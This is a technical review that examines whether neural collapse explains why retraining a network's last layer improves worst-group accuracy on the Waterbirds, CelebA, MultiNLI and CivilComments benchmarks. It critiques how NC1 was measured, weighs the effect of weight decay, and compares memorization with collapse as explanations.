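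A later result covers models closer to these architectures. In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) proved that, with either cross-entropy or squared error, the global optima of these networks are approximately collapsed, and that the approximation improves with depth. Their experiments on image and language data showed stronger collapse in deeper networks.

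The theorem assumes layer normalization, which rescales the activations of each example separately. BERT uses it, but ResNet-50 normalizes across a batch of examples. More importantly, the theorem describes the best possible weights, and training that stops after 20 passes over the data may end far from them.

### Weight decay and the choice of optimizer

Zhu and colleagues concluded from their theorem that the choice of optimizer should hardly matter. In experiments, they found collapse with stochastic gradient descent, Adam and a second-order method. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*. They planned 3,888 training runs of two small image networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR10, each lasting 200 passes through the training data, and discarded the runs that failed to train.

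In these runs, networks collapsed only when trained with weight decay. Zhao and colleagues do not rule out that collapse would eventually appear without it, and earlier theory shows that it can in a version of the unconstrained features model. Momentum strengthened the effect of weight decay. Two runs that differed only in momentum reached almost the same training loss but very different levels of measured collapse, so a low loss does not by itself show that a network has collapsed.

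The surprising result came from AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Adam adds the weight decay term to the gradient and rescales both together, while AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step. The table shows NC1 at the end of training for one network on FashionMNIST.

| Optimizer | Final NC1 | Change from the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.05 | −99.3% |
| Stochastic gradient descent, separate decay | 0.26 | −96.3% |
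| Adam | 0.04 | −99.5% |
| AdamW | 0.20 | −97.2% |

Zhao and colleagues explain the failure of AdamW through the sum of the last layer's weight vectors, which must go to zero if the second and third properties hold. The cross-entropy gradients for the different classes always sum to zero, so under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$, only the decay changes the sum of the weight vectors, and it multiplies it by $1-\eta\lambda$ at every step. The signs of the gradient entries need not sum to zero, however. For a simplified AdamW that uses only these signs, Zhao and colleagues proved in the unconstrained features model that the sum of the weight vectors settles at a value above zero.

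This proof has limited relevance to the retraining benchmarks. The sum of the weight vectors doesn't affect predictions, because it shifts all scores equally. With two classes, the two gradients are exact opposites, so their signs cancel and separate decay takes the sum to zero. The theorem also doesn't cover the first property, the one the hypothesis uses.

The measured NC1 values are more relevant, since AdamW's final value was about five times Adam's. But gradient descent with decay applied separately from the gradient ended higher still, even though Zhao and colleagues proved that it brings the sum of the weights to zero. With momentum, the same decay setting has a stronger effect when it enters through the gradient, so differences in decay strength may explain part of the gap. It is also unclear whether an NC1 of 0.20 counts as collapse. Zhao and colleagues point out that the measures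 level off above zero in runs of practical length, and that no strict criterion separates collapsed networks from uncollapsed ones.

### Classes of unequal size

The symmetric simplex depends on classes of equal size, and three of the four retraining benchmarks don't have them. Fang and colleagues applied their model to datasets with several large classes and several small ones. As the ratio between the class sizes grew, the weight vectors of the small classes moved closer together, and past a finite ratio they became identical. For any input, the network then gives all the small classes equal probability. Fang and colleagues called this *minority collapse*.

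Experiments with VGG and ResNet networks on FashionMNIST and CIFAR10 confirmed the prediction, with three, five or seven of the ten classes large and the rest small. This happens because the large classes dominate the average loss, so when the total size of the weights is limited, the optimum uses almost all of it to separate those classes.

"Minority" here means a small class, not a minority group. Waterbirds are the smaller class, but waterbirds on water are a majority group. Minority collapse requires at least two small classes that can merge, and none of the four benchmarks has them. Three have only one small class, and MultiNLI's classes are equal in size. Merged classes would also cause training errors, so minority collapse cannot happen in the terminal phase.

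Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyzed imbalanced classes when the network does fit every example. In the unconstrained features model with vanishing weight decay, the features of each class still converge to one point, but with more than two classes the arrangement of the points changes. For example, suppose there are four classes, two of them ten times as large as the others. Their formulas give an angle of 117 degrees between the weight vectors of the two large classes and 85 degrees between those of the two small ones, compared with 109 degrees for every pair in a balanced simplex. The weight vectors of the large classes are also about 1.4 times as long as those of the small classes.

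With two classes, the simplex remains the predicted arrangement at any degree of imbalance. Unequal class sizes therefore shouldn't change where the features end up on the two-class datasets Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, though they may change how long the features take to get there. When Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on unbalanced versions of three image datasets, greater imbalance left the network further from the predicted arrangement, and the features approached it more slowly than the weights did.

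Unequal groups within a class have no such effect in the model. The loss depends on the labels but not the backgrounds, so only class sizes affect the solution. The features of the 56 waterbirds on land should converge to the same point as those of the 1,057 on water.

### The conditions a benchmark network would have to meet

Zero training error is the first requirement, and nearly perfect accuracy may not be enough when some groups are small. Papyan and colleagues took 99.9% training accuracy as the start of the terminal phase on most datasets, to allow for mislabeled images. On Waterbirds this threshold allows about five errors, so the network must fit most of the 56 waterbirds on land. On CelebA it allows about 163, so the network could misclassify 12% of the blond men. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds met the condition.

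Training must then continue for a long time. The table compares the training length in one of the original experiments with the default lengths that Hill and colleagues used on the benchmarks.

| Dataset | Training examples | Passes | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (Papyan and colleagues) | 50,000 | 350 | 17.5 million |
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | 100 | 0.5 million |
| CelebA | 162,770 | 20 | 3.3 million |
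| MultiNLI | 206,175 | 20 | 4.1 million |
| CivilComments | 269,038 | 20 | 5.4 million |

The Waterbirds network processes about 1/36 as many examples as the CIFAR10 network, and the other benchmark networks process between a fifth and a third as many. The comparison is rough because the benchmark networks are pretrained and may fit their training sets sooner.

The last requirement is enough weight decay. Hill and colleagues used AdamW with a small decay. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the features and weights ended up further from collapse with weaker decay, and further with AdamW than with Adam.

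## Whether neural collapse occurs in the networks that get retrained

Hill and colleagues tested claim 1 by tracking NC1 while they trained networks on the four benchmarks. They used small networks for the workshop paper, then larger ones for the journal version. No network collapsed completely within the usual amount of training. The small networks partly collapsed on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but the larger ones showed no clear sign of collapse on any benchmark.

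### What NC1 measures with two classes

On the three benchmarks with two classes, NC1 reduces to $2v/D^2$, where $v$ is the within-class variance along the line that joins the class means and $D$ is the distance between them. The reason is that the means differ in only one direction. If $u$ is the unit vector that points from one mean to the other, the between-class covariance and its pseudo-inverse are

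$$\Sigma_B = \frac{D^2}{4}\,uu^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B^\dagger = \frac{4}{D^2}\,uu^\top$$

so only the variance along $u$, which is $v = u^\top \Sigma_W u$, enters the trace. *Extended Unconstrained Features Model for Exploring Deep Neural Collapse*, a 2022 paper on the theory of collapse, relates the measure to Fisher's ratio, a classical statistic for how well two classes separate.

Suppose the class means are 10 apart and the within-class standard deviation along the line between them is 2. Then $v = 4$ and NC1 is 0.08. If the features also vary in 2,047 other directions, with a variance of 0.1 in each, the total within-class variance rises from 4 to 208.7, but NC1 is still 0.08. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (2023) describes an alternative that divides the total within-class variance by the total between-class variance, which here is $D^2/4 = 25$. That ratio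 is 8.3, so the features look widely scattered on this measure even though NC1 suggests they have nearly collapsed.

A low NC1 therefore can't confirm claim 1, because the features may still vary in directions that NC1 doesn't measure. But a high NC1 can be evidence against it, because complete collapse would also remove the variance along the line.

If the features of each class follow a normal distribution along the line, with the same variance in both classes, a boundary halfway between the means misclassifies 0.6% of the examples when NC1 is 0.08, 6% when it is 0.2 and 24% when it is 1. A network can still fit every training example at an NC1 of 1, but only if its boundary is not at right angles to the line.

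No particular value of NC1, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance, marks the start of collapse. According to *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), the original experiments by Papyan and colleagues ended with NC1 at about $10^{-4}$ on MNIST but above 1 on ImageNet. Papyan and colleagues counted ImageNet as an example of collapse because NC1 was still falling.

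Comparing a network's NC1 on training data with its NC1 on held-out data requires no fixed threshold. It also fits the hypothesis that retraining helps because of the difference between the two.

The four-point Waterbirds example gives a rough idea of how large that difference has to be. There the classifier fails on new minority images only after collapse has removed about 94% of the within-class variance, which makes NC1 about 17 times as large on new data as on the training set. With a stronger spurious feature, the classifier would fail after less collapse. But it doesn't start to use the background until the examples have moved 53% of the way to their class means, so NC1 has to be at least 4.5 times as large on new data.

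### Small networks and large networks

The small networks were ResNet-18 and BERT-Tiny. The larger ones were ResNet-50, BERT-Base and, for images only, Swin-Tiny, which has about as many parameters as ResNet-50. Hill and colleagues trained each network with three random seeds, well past the usual stopping point. At the end of training, they also computed NC1 on the held-out set, which is 20% of the training data for Waterbirds and half of the validation data for the other benchmarks.

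| Benchmark | Small networks (workshop) | Larger networks (journal) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Partial collapse; held-out NC1 at least 10 times training NC1 | No clear collapse; the two within a factor of 10 |
| CelebA | No collapse; the two comparable | No clear collapse; the two within a factor of 10 |
| CivilComments | No collapse; the two comparable | No clear collapse; the two within a factor of 10 |
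| MultiNLI | Partial collapse; held-out NC1 at least 10 times training NC1 | No clear collapse; the two within a factor of 10 |

The small networks on CelebA and CivilComments showed no significant fall in NC1 after the first pass through the data, even when training lasted more than twice as long as usual. On Waterbirds, NC1 fell much further, with regular spikes that Hill and colleagues attribute to the learning-rate schedule. The tenfold gaps on Waterbirds and MultiNLI were measured at the end of these long runs. Engineers normally retrain the last layer of a network after much less training, when the gap may have been smaller.

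In the larger networks, NC1 fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly level, and it did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual training. Hill and colleagues nevertheless kept the workshop paper's wording that collapse "either does not occur or occurs after the standard number of epochs". The second possibility fits the small networks better than the large ones.

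The differences between benchmarks are also a problem for the hypothesis. If retraining worked by undoing the effects of collapse, the gains should have been larger on the benchmarks with more collapse. In the "free lunch" experiments, LaBonte and colleagues instead found large gains on CivilComments and moderate ones on CelebA, the two benchmarks on which the small networks did not collapse. On the two where those networks partly collapsed, the gains were doubtful (Waterbirds) or absent (MultiNLI). The comparison is loose because LaBonte and colleagues used larger networks and balanced the classes, and four benchmarks are too few to establish a trend. But the comparison doesn't depend on where one draws the line between collapsed and uncollapsed networks.

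The signs of collapse disappeared when the networks got larger, which is strange because a larger network can move its training features more freely, and Súkeník and colleagues saw stronger collapse in deeper networks. The difference could be real, since a ResNet-50 does not train exactly like a ResNet-18, but Hill and colleagues also changed how they computed NC1.

### Estimating NC1 with random vectors

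The definition of NC1 uses two covariance matrices with $N$ rows and $N$ columns, where $N$ is the number of features. For the ResNet-50, Hill and colleagues give $N$ as 100,352 and calculate that the matrices would take up 150 GiB of memory. They therefore used the *Hutchinson trace estimator*, which approximates the trace of a matrix $M$ without storing the matrix. It draws a random vector $z$ whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and computes

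$$z^\top M z = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij} z_i z_j$$

The products $z_i z_j$ average to zero when $i \ne j$ and to one when $i = j$, so the expected value is the sum of the diagonal entries, which is the trace. For NC1, $M = \Sigma_W \Sigma_B^\dagger$, and each estimate takes three steps:

1. Draw $z$ and solve $\Sigma_B x = z$ approximately for $x$.
2. Compute $\Sigma_W x$ by going through the examples one at a time.
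3. Take the dot product of the result with $z$.

The procedure needs only three vectors of length $N$, or about 2.3 MiB. Averaging over several random vectors makes the estimate more precise. Hill and colleagues used ten for the image networks and three for the language networks.

They show that with $J$ normally distributed random vectors, the variance of the estimate divided by the square of its mean is

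$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(MM^\top) + \mathrm{tr}(M^2)}{J\,(\mathrm{tr}\,M)^2}$$

They then argue that the numerator grows in proportion to $N$ and the denominator in proportion to $N^2$, so larger networks need fewer random vectors. This assumes that the number of non-zero eigenvalues of $M$ grows with $N$, which is false for NC1. With two classes, $\Sigma_B$ has rank one, so $M$ has only one non-zero eigenvalue, however large $N$ is. Then $\mathrm{tr}(M^2)$ equals $(\mathrm{tr}\,M)^2$, and $\mathrm{tr}(MM^\top)$ is at least as large, so the relative variance is at least $2/J$ at any network size.

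Hill and colleagues' formula implies, though they don't say so, that with two classes the standard deviation of a single estimate is at least 45% of the true value with ten random vectors and at least 82% with three. For MultiNLI, which has three classes, the rank is two and the minimum with three vectors is 58%. These minimums are reached only if $\Sigma_W u$ points in the same direction as $u$. If the two are 60 degrees apart, the standard deviation with two classes and ten vectors rises from 45% to 71%.

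The plots show averages over three seeds. If each run used new random vectors, averaging would lower the minimum to 26% on the image datasets, 47% on CivilComments and 33% on MultiNLI. The error bars also combine estimator noise with real differences between the trained networks.

This much noise makes the size of the gap between training and held-out data uncertain, especially on CivilComments. Even in the best case, a true 20-fold gap on CivilComments would appear as sixfold or less roughly 5% of the time. But the noise is unlikely to hide complete collapse, because as all the within-class variance goes to zero, so does $M$, and every estimate shrinks with it.

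The first step of the procedure is a more serious concern. When $\Sigma_B$ has rank one, $\Sigma_B x = z$ has no exact solution unless $z$ lies along $u$. The solver has to return the shortest of the vectors that come closest to solving it, and that vector lies along $u$. If the solver leaves a component of $x$ in any other direction, the estimate includes variance that NC1 excludes and can be far too high. Some standard iterative solvers can fail in this way. Hill and colleagues say only that theirs is iterative, and they report no comparison with exact values.

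They could have avoided both problems by computing NC1 exactly, which doesn't require large matrices. One pass through the data gives the two class means and the distance $D$ between them, and a second pass gives the variance $v$ of the features along the line through the means. NC1 is then $2v/D^2$. This calculation has no sampling error and uses about as much memory as the estimator. With three classes, the same method works on the plane through the three means.

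### The layer where the measurement took place

The last layer of a ResNet-50 takes in 2,048 numbers, not 100,352. Two exact covariance matrices for 2,048 dimensions would need only 64 MiB, so there would have been no reason to estimate them. The other dimensions in the journal paper are also much too large to be the input to the last layer. All of them match activations from earlier in the network, where each position in the image or text still has its own vector.

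| Network and data | Stated dimension | Factors | Input to the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, images | 100,352 | 7 × 7 positions × 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Swin-Tiny, images | 37,632 | 7 × 7 positions × 768 | 768 |
| BERT-Base, CivilComments | 168,960 | 220 tokens × 768 | 768 |
| BERT-Base, MultiNLI | 98,304 | 128 tokens × 768 | 768 |

Hill and colleagues write that they measured the features of the penultimate layer. The README of the code released with their workshop paper doesn't specify the layer. The dimensions strongly suggest that they computed NC1 before *pooling*, the step that reduces the vectors for all positions to a single vector.

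This may matter little for the image networks. ResNet-50 and Swin-Tiny pool by averaging over the 49 positions. If the average difference between the classes is the same at every position, the line between the class means gives every position equal weight. Projecting onto that line is then the same as averaging first, up to a scale factor that cancels in $2v/D^2$, so NC1 is the same before and after pooling.

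When the difference between classes varies across positions, pooling can raise or lower NC1. For example, if the classes differ at only one position and each position has independent noise of the same size, averaging reduces the difference more than the noise, and NC1 is 49 times as high after pooling. So the measurements on images are not necessarily biased against finding collapse.

The problem is greater for the language networks. A standard BERT classifier passes only the first position's vector through one more trained layer and then to the last layer, instead of averaging over positions. The loss does not depend on the final vectors at the other 127 or 219 positions, so training doesn't directly push them toward their class means. If the measurement included them, NC1 could stay high on both training and held-out data even though the last layer's input had collapsed.

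The extra layer adds to the problem because activations before it should be less collapsed than those the classifier uses. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) gives a theoretical reason why within-class variability should shrink from one layer to the next, and cites several experiments in which it does. If the earlier measurement used a different layer, this might explain why the partial collapse on MultiNLI disappeared in the journal version. The journal results for CivilComments and MultiNLI are therefore weak evidence against claim 1. The workshop result for CivilComments doesn't rely on the random-vector estimator, as far as the paper describes it, but it comes from a much smaller network.

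### Training with almost no weight decay

Hill and colleagues' training setup also limits how far the result applies. By default, they used AdamW with an initial learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a weight decay of $10^{-4}$ and batches of 32 examples, with a cosine learning rate schedule on images and a linear one on text.

With these settings, weight decay shrinks each weight by at most one part in a billion per step. A standard run takes about 12,000 steps on Waterbirds and 168,000 on CivilComments, the longest of the four. Weight decay therefore shrinks the weights by a negligible amount, less than 0.02% over a full run and less than 0.06% over one three times as long.

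Collapse was unlikely under these conditions, since Zhao and colleagues saw it only with weight decay. AdamW alone doesn't explain the flat curves, because NC1 still fell by 97% in their AdamW run, although that network started from random rather than pretrained weights.

Other features of the training may have slowed collapse. Hill and colleagues applied random crops and flips to the images, so the network rarely saw the same input twice. They don't report training error alongside NC1, so we can't tell whether every network reached the terminal phase. They also note that they left some wrong labels in Waterbirds uncorrected. For collapse to occur, the network has to map the features of a waterbird mislabeled as a landbird to the landbird mean, even though the bird looks like the other waterbirds.

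*Evaluating the Fairness of Neural Collapse in Medical Image Classification* (2024) examines the effect of wrong labels more directly. In its training data, one group of patients is underdiagnosed, so some sick patients in that group are labeled "healthy". Networks trained on such data collapsed more slowly. The study also computes NC1 separately for each group to measure how closely the group's members approach their class mean.

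Hill and colleagues computed NC1 only for all groups together, so it mostly reflects the majority groups. Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training images and have almost no effect on the overall value, so NC1 could fall while they remained far from the mean of the blond class, or stay level while they moved close to it. Computing NC1 separately for each group would show whether minority examples move toward a mean that the majority dominates. No other team seems to have published per-group values, or even overall NC1 values for ordinary ERM, on the four benchmarks.

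Weight decay is the most important of these limits, because many engineers use more of it. When Kirichenko and colleagues increased weight decay tenfold on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell sharply, but accuracy after retraining fell much less. The hypothesis predicts this if the extra decay caused the features to collapse. But stronger decay could also have made the network rely on the background in some other way, and Kirichenko and colleagues did not measure NC1. Measuring it on that network would be a better test of claim 1 than training the existing networks for longer.

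Some of the evidence from CelebA doesn't rely on NC1, so these limits don't affect it. Kirichenko and colleagues improved robustness on CelebA by retraining the last layer on group-balanced training images. That improvement rules out complete collapse in their networks, but not partial collapse.

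## Whether collapse biases a classifier and new data escapes it

The networks in the retraining experiments may not have collapsed, but claims 2 and 3 could still hold for networks that do. Claim 2 is that collapse biases the classifier because majority groups dominate the class means. The evidence for it is weak, since ERM networks are most biased at the start of training, long before any collapse. Claim 3, that the features of new examples don't collapse, holds up better. Retraining does work better on minority examples that the network has never seen, but memorization could explain that difference without collapse.

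### Class means and group means

Published findings on collapse and bias seem to conflict. Hill et al. cite Xu et al. (2025) as finding that collapse makes representations less biased, and Lu et al. (2024) as finding that it makes groups less separable. Hill et al. conclude that the role of collapse in ERM's accuracy on minority groups is still unclear.

The two findings are compatible. Once all landbirds have the same features, the last layer gives the same output for landbirds on land and landbirds on water. Whether this helps the minority group depends on which examples have collapsed. If the features of new images also collapse to the mean of their correct class, the classifier is accurate on every group. If only the training images collapse, the result can be the biased classifier of claim 2.

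The effect of collapse also depends on whether the features collapse to class means or to group means. Suppose the features of each Waterbirds group collapse to their own point. The last layer must then separate four distinct points, as in the four-point dataset before any collapse, and the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background. Within-class variance stays high because each class still occupies two points.

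So a finding that more collapsed networks are fairer contradicts claim 2 only if it is about collapse to class means on training data with unbalanced groups. Even then, a correlation across networks would not show that collapse makes them fairer, because longer training and stronger weight decay increase collapse but also change which features a network learns.

### Bias before collapse

A better test follows one network through training. In *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022) trained a ResNet-50 by ERM on 70% of the Waterbirds training set and saved it at many points. They then retrained the last layer of each saved network on the other 30%, using group distributionally robust optimization. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent, with epochs (passes through the data) numbered from zero.

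| Epoch of ERM | ERM, validation | Retrained, validation | Retrained, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 5 | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| 1 | 13.5 | 87.6 | 85.5 |
| 10 | 40.6 | 90.2 | 88.0 |
| 50 | 55.0 | 91.0 | 89.7 |
| 100 | 57.1 | 90.2 | 89.2 |
| 200 | 52.6 | 90.2 | 88.2 |
| 250 | 59.4 | 90.4 | 87.7 |

The paper prints the first ERM value as 0.05. This must be a fraction rather than a percentage, because one image in a validation group of 133 is 0.75% of the group.

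The ERM classifier was most biased, and retraining helped most, after one epoch, when the features had hardly had time to collapse. The bias fell over the next 50 epochs and then showed no clear trend. If collapse were its main cause, the bias should have grown late in training. The retrained classifiers' test accuracy fell by two points between epochs 50 and 250, but that is a small change in what appears to be a single run. Nguyen and colleagues did not measure NC1, so collapse could still have added some bias late in training while better core features removed some.

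Theory also predicts early bias. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) analyze a simplified network whose training is close to that of a linear model. Let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the spurious and core features, and $\alpha$ the share of majority examples. They prove that if

$$\beta^s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta^c$$

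then for some time after training starts, the expected loss is below $\log 2$ on every majority example and above it on every minority example. A loss of $\log 2$ is what a network gets by giving both classes equal probability, so the network starts out wrong on the minority groups. On Waterbirds $\alpha$ is 0.95, so the background only has to be about 1.1 times as strong as the bird.

If strength means the square of a feature's size, the four-point dataset gives a biased classifier on fully collapsed features under exactly the same condition. We therefore can't tell from the bias alone whether early training or collapse caused it.

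The two causes differ in their effect on training images. Under claim 2, a collapsed network correctly classifies the minority images it was trained on and fails only on new ones. On both image benchmarks, Nguyen and colleagues compared ERM accuracy on the 70% of images used for training with accuracy on the 30% held out.

| Group | Seen in training | New |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 100 | 99.6 |
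| Landbirds on water | 100 | 76.7 |
| Waterbirds on land | 100 | 44.4 |
| Waterbirds on water | 100 | 90.8 |
| Non-blond women | 96.7 | 95.8 |
| Non-blond men | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Blond women | 89.9 | 86.8 |
| Blond men | 46.3 | 35.5 |

The Waterbirds results fit claim 2, though the 44.4% figure comes from only 18 images, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere between 25% and 66%. The CelebA results do not fit. The network misclassified 54% of the blond men in its own training set, so their features can't have collapsed to the mean of the blond class. It misclassified 65% of new blond men, so most of the failure on new images was already present in training.

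### Collapse on new data

Hui and colleagues, the source of claim 3, described collapse as a fact about optimization, not generalization. They noted that the original description of collapse did not separate training data from test data, and they defined three versions of collapse. Let $h_S^t(x)$ be the features of input $x$ after $t$ steps of training on a set $S$.

- Training collapse means that $h_S^t(x_i) \to \mu_{y_i}$ for every training example $x_i$ with label $y_i$.
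- Weak test collapse means that the features of a new input converge to one of the points $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$, which may belong to the wrong class.
- Strong test collapse means that they converge to the point of the input's most probable class.

Both definitions of test collapse require it to occur for training sets of every size as the number of training steps goes to infinity. Strong test collapse is therefore impossible in practice, because a network trained on ten images would have to classify all new images as well as any classifier could. Weak test collapse is possible but unlikely, because the network would have to map a continuous range of inputs to $K$ points. Adding layers that replace the features with a code for the predicted class could force weak test collapse.

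Hui and colleagues trained ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks from scratch on five datasets of small images, for 80,000 steps each. They measured collapse as the total within-class variance divided by the total between-class variance. This measure includes directions that NC1 ignores. Every network reached zero training error, but the measure did not always come close to zero on the training data. On test data it always stayed well above zero and far above its training value.

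These results support claim 3 for ordinary image classification, but the datasets contained no deliberate spurious feature and no text, and the networks were not pretrained. The definitions are also stricter than necessary, because the hypothesis requires only that new features be much more spread out than training features, even if the new features have partly collapsed.

This difference depends on the amount of data. When Hui and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR10 training set from 12,500 to 50,000 images, the measure fell on test data and rose on training data. They caution that it might reach zero on every training set if training never stopped. In runs of practical length, though, the difference should be smaller for large datasets. If the hypothesis is right, retraining should therefore help less on CelebA than on Waterbirds, which is smaller. The "free lunch" experiments suggest that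 it helps more on CelebA, although their held-out sets for Waterbirds were tiny.

In another experiment, they sorted eight CIFAR10 classes into animals and objects, trained a ResNet-18 to tell the two apart, and saved it at several points during training. They then fine-tuned each saved network to recognize all eight classes. The more a network's training features had collapsed, the lower its accuracy after fine-tuning. The classes within "animals" resemble the groups within "waterbirds", because in both cases training on the label doesn't require the network to keep them apart. So collapse may also damage the features of new data, on which retraining depends. But this evidence is only a correlation, since the more collapsed networks had presumably also trained for longer. Fine-tuning also changed every layer, not just the last.

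### When collapse does carry over

Two months before Hui and colleagues, Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, had reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that collapse extends to new examples and even to new classes. They measured how tightly two classes cluster by

$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_1 + \mathrm{Var}_2}{2\,\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_k$ is the total variance of the features in class $k$. They proved that, with high probability,

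$$V_{\text{new}} \le (V_{\text{train}} + B)(1 + A)^2$$

The terms $A$ and $B$ depend on how much averages over the training examples differ from averages over the whole population. For networks with bounded weights, these terms typically shrink like $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples per class. With enough data, tight clustering of the training examples therefore implies that new examples also cluster tightly.

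Hui and colleagues replied that this is not collapse in their sense, because the spread on new data disappears only as the dataset grows, not as training continues. The bound is compatible with claim 3. Suppose $A$ is 0.1, $B$ is 0.05 and $V_{\text{train}}$ has fallen to 0.001. The bound then allows $V_{\text{new}}$ to be 0.062, which is 62 times $V_{\text{train}}$. Further training can shrink $V_{\text{train}}$ but does not remove $B$.

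Neither side's measure says much about minority groups, because both average over whole classes. About 5% of the Waterbirds training images of waterbirds have a land background. Imagine that on new data, with the same proportions, every one of them lands exactly on the landbird point, while all other images land on the point of their own class. If $q$ is the minority share of the waterbird class, then

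$$V_{\text{new}} = \frac{q}{2(1-q)} \approx 0.026$$

The classes look tightly clustered, but worst-group accuracy is zero. For retraining, the relevant difference is whether the network has already seen the minority examples.

### Retraining on seen and new examples

Two teams compared retraining the last layer on data the network had already seen with retraining it on new data. Nguyen and colleagues retrained with group labels, using either the ERM data or a separate 30% of the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues compared group-balanced training data with group-balanced validation data. They also tested a third version, in which they removed minority groups from the ERM training set and used them for retraining, so the network had already seen the majority examples in the retraining set but not the minority ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

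| Benchmark | Nguyen: seen data | Nguyen: new data | Kirichenko: seen data | Kirichenko: only minority new | Kirichenko: all new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.2 | 89.6 | 90.2 | 89.9 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 69.2 | 90.6 | 80.7 | 89.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 77.9 | 71.5 | 73.0 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | 67.6 | 68.6 | 58.0 | 66.5 | 70.1 |

New data gave higher accuracy on every benchmark in both studies, but the size of the gap differed between them. On Waterbirds, Nguyen et al. found a gap of 14 points, while Kirichenko et al. found one of less than three. On CivilComments, Kirichenko et al. found a gap of 12 points, while Nguyen et al. found a gap of one point, which is within the noise.

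The fitting procedure may explain part of this disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues describe their second stage as fine-tuning, so the last layer apparently started from its ERM weights. By then the loss and gradients on familiar Waterbirds images were close to zero, and Nguyen and colleagues themselves note that the classifier could learn little more from such examples. The last layer would therefore have stayed near its starting point regardless of the features.

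Kirichenko and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting a new last layer from scratch. They also tuned the class weights when retraining on training data but not on validation data, which should have favored the training data, if anything. The gaps they found are therefore better evidence of a real difference in the features, and they are large on CelebA and CivilComments.

Making only the minority examples new raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 80.7% to 89.0%, as high as with entirely new data. On CivilComments it closed about 70% of the gap. Both retraining sets came from the training data and had balanced groups, so neither better balance nor a difference between training and validation data can explain the improvement. The network also differed, but the one trained without the minority examples was much worse before retraining. On CelebA, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 21.7%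 when it was trained without blond men and 46.9% when it was trained with them.

Kirichenko and colleagues explain the result as a shift in the features of minority examples. Features of minority examples the network has trained on follow a different distribution from those of new minority examples, so a last layer fitted to one will do worse on the other. When they plotted Waterbirds features along the two directions of greatest variation, the minority groups in the retraining set matched those in the test set only if the network had not trained on the retraining examples. In a t-SNE plot by Nguyen and colleagues, new minority images appeared more clearly separated from the majority groups than those the network had trained on, though t-SNE can distort distances when it draws high-dimensional data in two dimensions.

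The plots support the most important part of claim 3, that familiar and new examples have different features. They don't show that the familiar examples had moved to their class means. Showing that would require measuring each minority group's distance from its class mean, and the spread within the group, on both familiar and new data.

The difference also seems to matter in only one direction. After Nguyen and colleagues fitted the last layer to new CelebA images, it correctly classified 91.8% of the blond men in the ERM training set, up from 46.3%. The features of those men must have contained the information needed to recognize blond hair, even though the original last layer used it poorly.

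### Memorization without collapse

A network memorizes an example when it gets it right only because it trained on it. Because Nguyen and colleagues split their data at random, the gap between accuracy on training examples and accuracy on new ones roughly estimates how common memorization is in each group. On Waterbirds, the estimate is 56% for waterbirds on land and 23% for landbirds on water, compared with 9% for waterbirds on water and almost zero for landbirds on land. On CelebA, it is only 11% for blond men.

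Nguyen and colleagues suggest that memorization makes familiar examples a poor guide to new ones, and the four-point dataset can show how this might work. Suppose the network gives each minority training image an extra feature of its own. This private feature has size $p$, takes the sign of the image's label and is zero for every other image. Let there be $n$ minority images, half of them in each class. The maximum-margin classifier puts some weight $w_1$ on the bird, $w_2$ on the background and $u$ on each private feature, subject to

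$$w_1 + 1.5w_2 \ge 1, \qquad w_1 - 1.5w_2 + pu \ge 1$$

for majority and minority images respectively. At the optimum both hold with equality. Substituting $w_1 = 1 - 1.5w_2$ and $u = 3w_2/p$ into the squared length of the weights and minimizing gives

$$w_2 = \frac{1.5}{3.25 + 9n/p^2}$$

A new minority image has no private feature, so its margin is $w_1 - 1.5w_2 = 1 - 3w_2$. This is negative when $w_2 > 1/3$, which happens once $p$ exceeds about $2.7\sqrt{n}$. The classifier then classifies every training image correctly but misclassifies every new minority image, as it would after collapse. Retraining on new images, which have no private features, restores the robust weights $(1, 0)$.

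In this example the features within each class have spread out instead of shrinking together. Unlike in the collapsed version, the number of minority images matters. The private features would have to be about 42 units long with 240 minority images but only 8.5 with ten, so small groups are easier to memorize. Real networks may not have private features of this size, so the calculation shows only that collapse isn't necessary for the effect. Memorization and collapse can also occur together, as in the networks that collapsed on random labels.

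More recent evidence for memorization is suggestive but indirect. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds until it converged, then blurred every training image and checked whether the prediction changed. It changed for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but only for 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar concludes that the network had fitted the minority images one by one, which left its predictions for them fragile.

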